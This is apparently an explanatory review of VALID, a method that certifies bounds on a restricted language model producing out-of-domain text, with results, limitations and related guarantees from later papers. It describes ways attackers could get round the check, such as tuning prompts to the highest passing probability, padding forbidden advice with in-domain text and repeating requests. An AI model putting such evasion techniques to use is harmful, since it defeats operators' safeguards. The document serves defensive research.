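Suppose *k* = 2, *T* = 3 and each reply has three tokens. The check then accepts a reply if the main model's probability is at most 2⁶ = 64 times the guide's. A medical reply with a guide probability of 0.001 and a main-model probability of 0.02 passes, since the ratio is 20. A reply about tax might have a guide probability of one in a million. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model give this reply half the time, the ratio is 500,000 and the check rejects it. The attacker does best with a prompt that gives the reply the highest probability that still passes, which is 64 in a million per try. Over three tries, the limit is 192 in a million, or about one in 5,200.

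A normal jailbreak makes the forbidden reply more likely, but this method rejects a reply that becomes too likely.

### How tight the bounds were

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains.

| Intended domain | Main model | Guide's parameters | Outside texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 34 million | film reviews, sentence pairs, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 109 million | the same, plus news on other subjects |
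| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | answers to general-knowledge questions |

When *k* was set so that the check rejected 10% of legitimate replies, 95% of the outside texts in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

Any particular long text is already improbable, so a small limit on its probability is less impressive. The paper therefore also reports a "constriction ratio", the main model's probability for a text divided by VALID's limit. A ratio above 1 means the limit is lower than the text's probability under an ordinary prompt. For medicine, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99% of texts outside the domain had a ratio above 10⁶. These figures understate the improvement, because an attacker's prompt could make a text much more likely than an ordinary prompt does.

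Those texts came from datasets. In use, the check would be applied to replies that the main model wrote itself, and the results for these were more mixed. With 10% of legitimate replies rejected, the median ratio was even higher, at 10³³, but a tenth of the outside replies had ratios of 10⁻⁸ or lower, meaning that the limit was at least 100 million times higher than the probability the main model already gave them. With only 1% of legitimate replies rejected, the median fell to 10⁻¹⁰, so the limit added nothing for most outside replies. On the dataset texts, a threshold with the same 1% rejection rate had given a median of 10¹⁹.

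A domain certificate is harder to achieve because it depends on the worst outside text. In medicine, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of legitimate replies with one try. Allowing five tries roughly halved the rejections at many settings, and even ten tries loosen the bound only tenfold. For many of the rejected requests, the check must have rejected nearly everything the main model wrote, because if every try had the same independent 10% chance of rejection, five tries would cut the rejection rate to 0.001%.

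### Legitimate replies that the guide finds unusual

Emde and colleagues also measured how much medical ability the main model kept under VALID. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research, an item counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the check accepted the dataset's written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. The score doesn't measure whether the main model's own written answers were right or would have passed the check.

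The guide had trained on PubMedQA's training questions, so PubMedQA was a favorable test. On MMLU's medical and related subjects, the score was 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which is no limit because every probability is at most 1. At a threshold loose enough for a score of 65%, the limit for the worst text outside the domain was above 1.

Many of the MMLU answers were medical but written in a style the guide had rarely or never seen, so it gave them low probabilities. A shop would face the same problem when customers ask about a new product. Training the guide on more varied text from the intended domain should help, and Emde and colleagues expect that exam-style examples would have improved the MMLU score.

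The guide can't replace the main model. In a toy character-sorting task, a small model trained only on the intended task produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for a larger model trained on several tasks. The guide only has to recognize plausible replies, which is easier than writing them. Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

### Texts and meanings

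The same tax advice can be worded in many ways. If a reply has 40 places where either of two words would do, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, versions of it. If a certificate limits the probability of each version to 10⁻¹⁰, the limit on the probability of getting any of them is about 110, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The true probability may well be tiny, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

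The guide also can't assess a reply in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer when a user asks about filing a return but a terrible one when the user asks how often to shower, and the check might accept it in both cases. Training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply would help. The guide may also fail to distinguish a true medical statement from a similarly worded false one.

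An operator could in principle define the forbidden set by meaning, but it may then be impossible for any program to check it perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that no perfect guardrail exists for an undecidable policy, meaning one that no program can apply correctly in every case. One example is a ban on code that would ever delete a file. The limit also applies when the guard is a language model. But the result doesn't set a minimum error rate for ordinary use, so an imperfect check can still be useful.

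### A certificate on a finite sample

Emde and colleagues calculate the domain certificate on a sample of texts from outside the domain. The bound is proved for each text in the sample, but the claim that other out-of-domain texts have similarly low bounds is an ordinary generalization from a test set and has all the usual problems of choosing one.

A perfect certificate is easy to get on a known sample. A filter that blocks those exact texts would give each of them a probability of zero for every prompt and would hardly ever reject a legitimate reply, but it wouldn't block any other text. VALID's results are better evidence because its guide never trained on the outside texts. Even so, the value of ε on a sample is weak evidence about other texts unless the sample is varied and new to the method.

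The choice of texts also affects the result. Emde and colleagues removed general-knowledge answers that could have been medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on replies of at least 10 tokens. In the news experiment, the out-of-domain texts with the highest likelihood included strings that repeated phrases such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", so they reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum. A domain certificate is a claim about the maximum, so a percentile doesn't establish one even for the sample, although leaving out meaningless strings is reasonable.

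### Length and padding

If *g* is the guide's average probability per token (the geometric mean), the bound is *T* · (2^*k* · *g*)^*N*. It shrinks as the reply gets longer only if 2^*k* · *g* is below 1. In the medical experiment, the threshold that best separated intended from outside dataset texts was *k* = 5.35, so 2^*k* is about 41. With one try and a *g* of 2%, the bound is about 0.13 for a 10-token reply and about 10⁻⁹ for a 100-token one, so short outside replies are hard to certify. With a *g* of 3%, the bound is above 1 at any length.

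The check accounts for a reply's length because the ratio between the two models' probabilities normally grows with each token. If the main model gives every token of a legitimate reply twice the guide's probability, the ratio is 2¹⁰ after 10 tokens and 2¹⁰⁰ after 100. A fixed limit would therefore reject any such reply that was long enough.

But this allowance lets ordinary text offset forbidden text. Suppose *k* is 5, and 10 tokens of tax advice each have a log ratio of 20. Their total is 200, above the limit of 50, so the check rejects them. If the same advice follows 90 tokens of medical text with a log ratio of 3 each, the total is 470 and the limit is 500, so the whole reply passes. Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which an attacker prompts the main model to copy a string to which the guide assigns a high probability. They argue that this would be difficult because the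 attacker can't see the guide's scores, but they don't report testing it.

### A better guide

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps VALID's acceptance rule but replaces its guide. It fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B, a pretrained language model, on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical answers. One version learns to assign higher probabilities to medical answers and lower probabilities to non-medical ones. Another is a classifier that gives each reply a single score.

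They also retested the original VALID guide. The table shows PubMedQA scores at two levels of certification.

| Guide | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original report | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, retested | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained, outside probabilities lowered | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pretrained, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The paper doesn't explain why the score fell from 47.7% to 0.4% when the retest used the published guide. The most likely cause is the outside sample, which Zhang, Qian and colleagues drew from chatbot conversations as well as general-knowledge answers. A single outside text to which the guide assigns a high probability is enough to force a much stricter threshold. If so, the original score depended heavily on an easy sample.

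VALID also did badly in their other tests. On real conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection, it rejected more than half of legitimate medical replies at every threshold that gave a limit below 1, while the two new guides could keep rejections below 20%. On mathematics problems disguised as medical stories, VALID had to reject at least 30% of legitimate replies to give any meaningful limit. The classifier separated legitimate replies from the rest perfectly, though this test had only 100 problems. The classifier was also the best at spotting false medical explanations written in a convincing style, though far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.80 for VALID.

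The proof still works with a classifier, because it requires only that the guide's score not depend on the prompt. The score doesn't have to be a probability. But this also lets training push the limits for familiar out-of-domain texts almost arbitrarily low. The two new guides had median constriction ratios of thousands of orders of magnitude, but lowering the limit further isn't useful once a text is too improbable ever to appear. How the guides handle unfamiliar out-of-domain texts matters more, and the evidence for that is ordinary test-set results.

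### Bounds on whole sets of replies

VALID adapts a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023 to keep models from reproducing copyrighted works. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes their guarantee, which limits the probability of a whole set of outputs to a fixed multiple of its probability under a safe model. VALID would have a guarantee of this kind if it used one limit *K* for every reply instead of *kN*. The factor 2^*K* would then be the same for every text, and adding up the bounds over the forbidden set would give

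*M*(*F* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^*K* · *G*(*F*),

where *G*(*F*) is the probability that the guide itself writes something forbidden. This would cover every wording of the tax advice at once. But accepting the 100-token reply from the earlier example would require a *K* of 100, and the bound would then be useful only if the guide wrote forbidden text less than once in 10³⁰ attempts.

Limits that grow with the length of a response can easily become meaningless. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a copyright defense that limits how far a system's output can diverge from a safe model's. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that such a limit guarantees nothing about a text once it reaches −log *p*, where *p* is the text's probability under the safe model. For a typical protected passage of 50 tokens, that value was about 160 in natural logarithms. At the published setting,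 the limit for a 200-token response was 600, too loose to rule out any of the 758 passages tested.

Vijayavallabh proposes an alternative whose bound doesn't depend on length. The system draws *n* complete replies from the safe model and returns one of them, chosen by any rule. It can return a forbidden reply only if that reply was among the *n* drawn, so the probability is at most *n* times what it was under the safe model. The same bound holds for any set of replies. In a restricted chatbot, the safe model would have to be good enough to serve customers by itself, because choosing among its replies can't add an ability it lacks. The safe model would also have to read the prompt, so its own rate of forbidden replies could vary by prompt. To certify that the system's rate of forbidden replies is below 1% when *n* is 64, an evaluator would need 19,200 draws from the safe model without a forbidden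 reply, and the result would apply only to the kind of prompt tested.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models rather than rely on one being safe. The system draws a reply from a random model and is more likely to accept it if the other models also assign it a high probability. It abstains after *R* failed rounds. For any set of unsafe outputs, the system's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. The operator chooses *s* but doesn't need to know which models are safest. If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk on some prompt, and *R* is 10, the system's risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. But a jailbreak that works on all three defeats the method. Ordinary models would also all answer a harmless question outside the domain, such as one about tax, so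 each model would first need its own restriction. If safe models word their replies too differently, the system often abstains.

### What the guarantee covers

VALID's certificate applies to the main model, the guide and the acceptance rule together. Like any gate, VALID offers no protection if someone can run the main model alone.

The operator also has to run the system exactly as the proof assumes. The check uses the main model's actual probability of drawing the reply, so changing the sampling settings without changing the calculation would break the guarantee. An operator who rents the main model from a provider that doesn't report these probabilities can't use VALID. The limit also applies to each request separately, so if it is 10⁻¹⁰, an attacker who sends a million requests could have up to a 10⁻⁴ chance of getting a particular forbidden text at least once.
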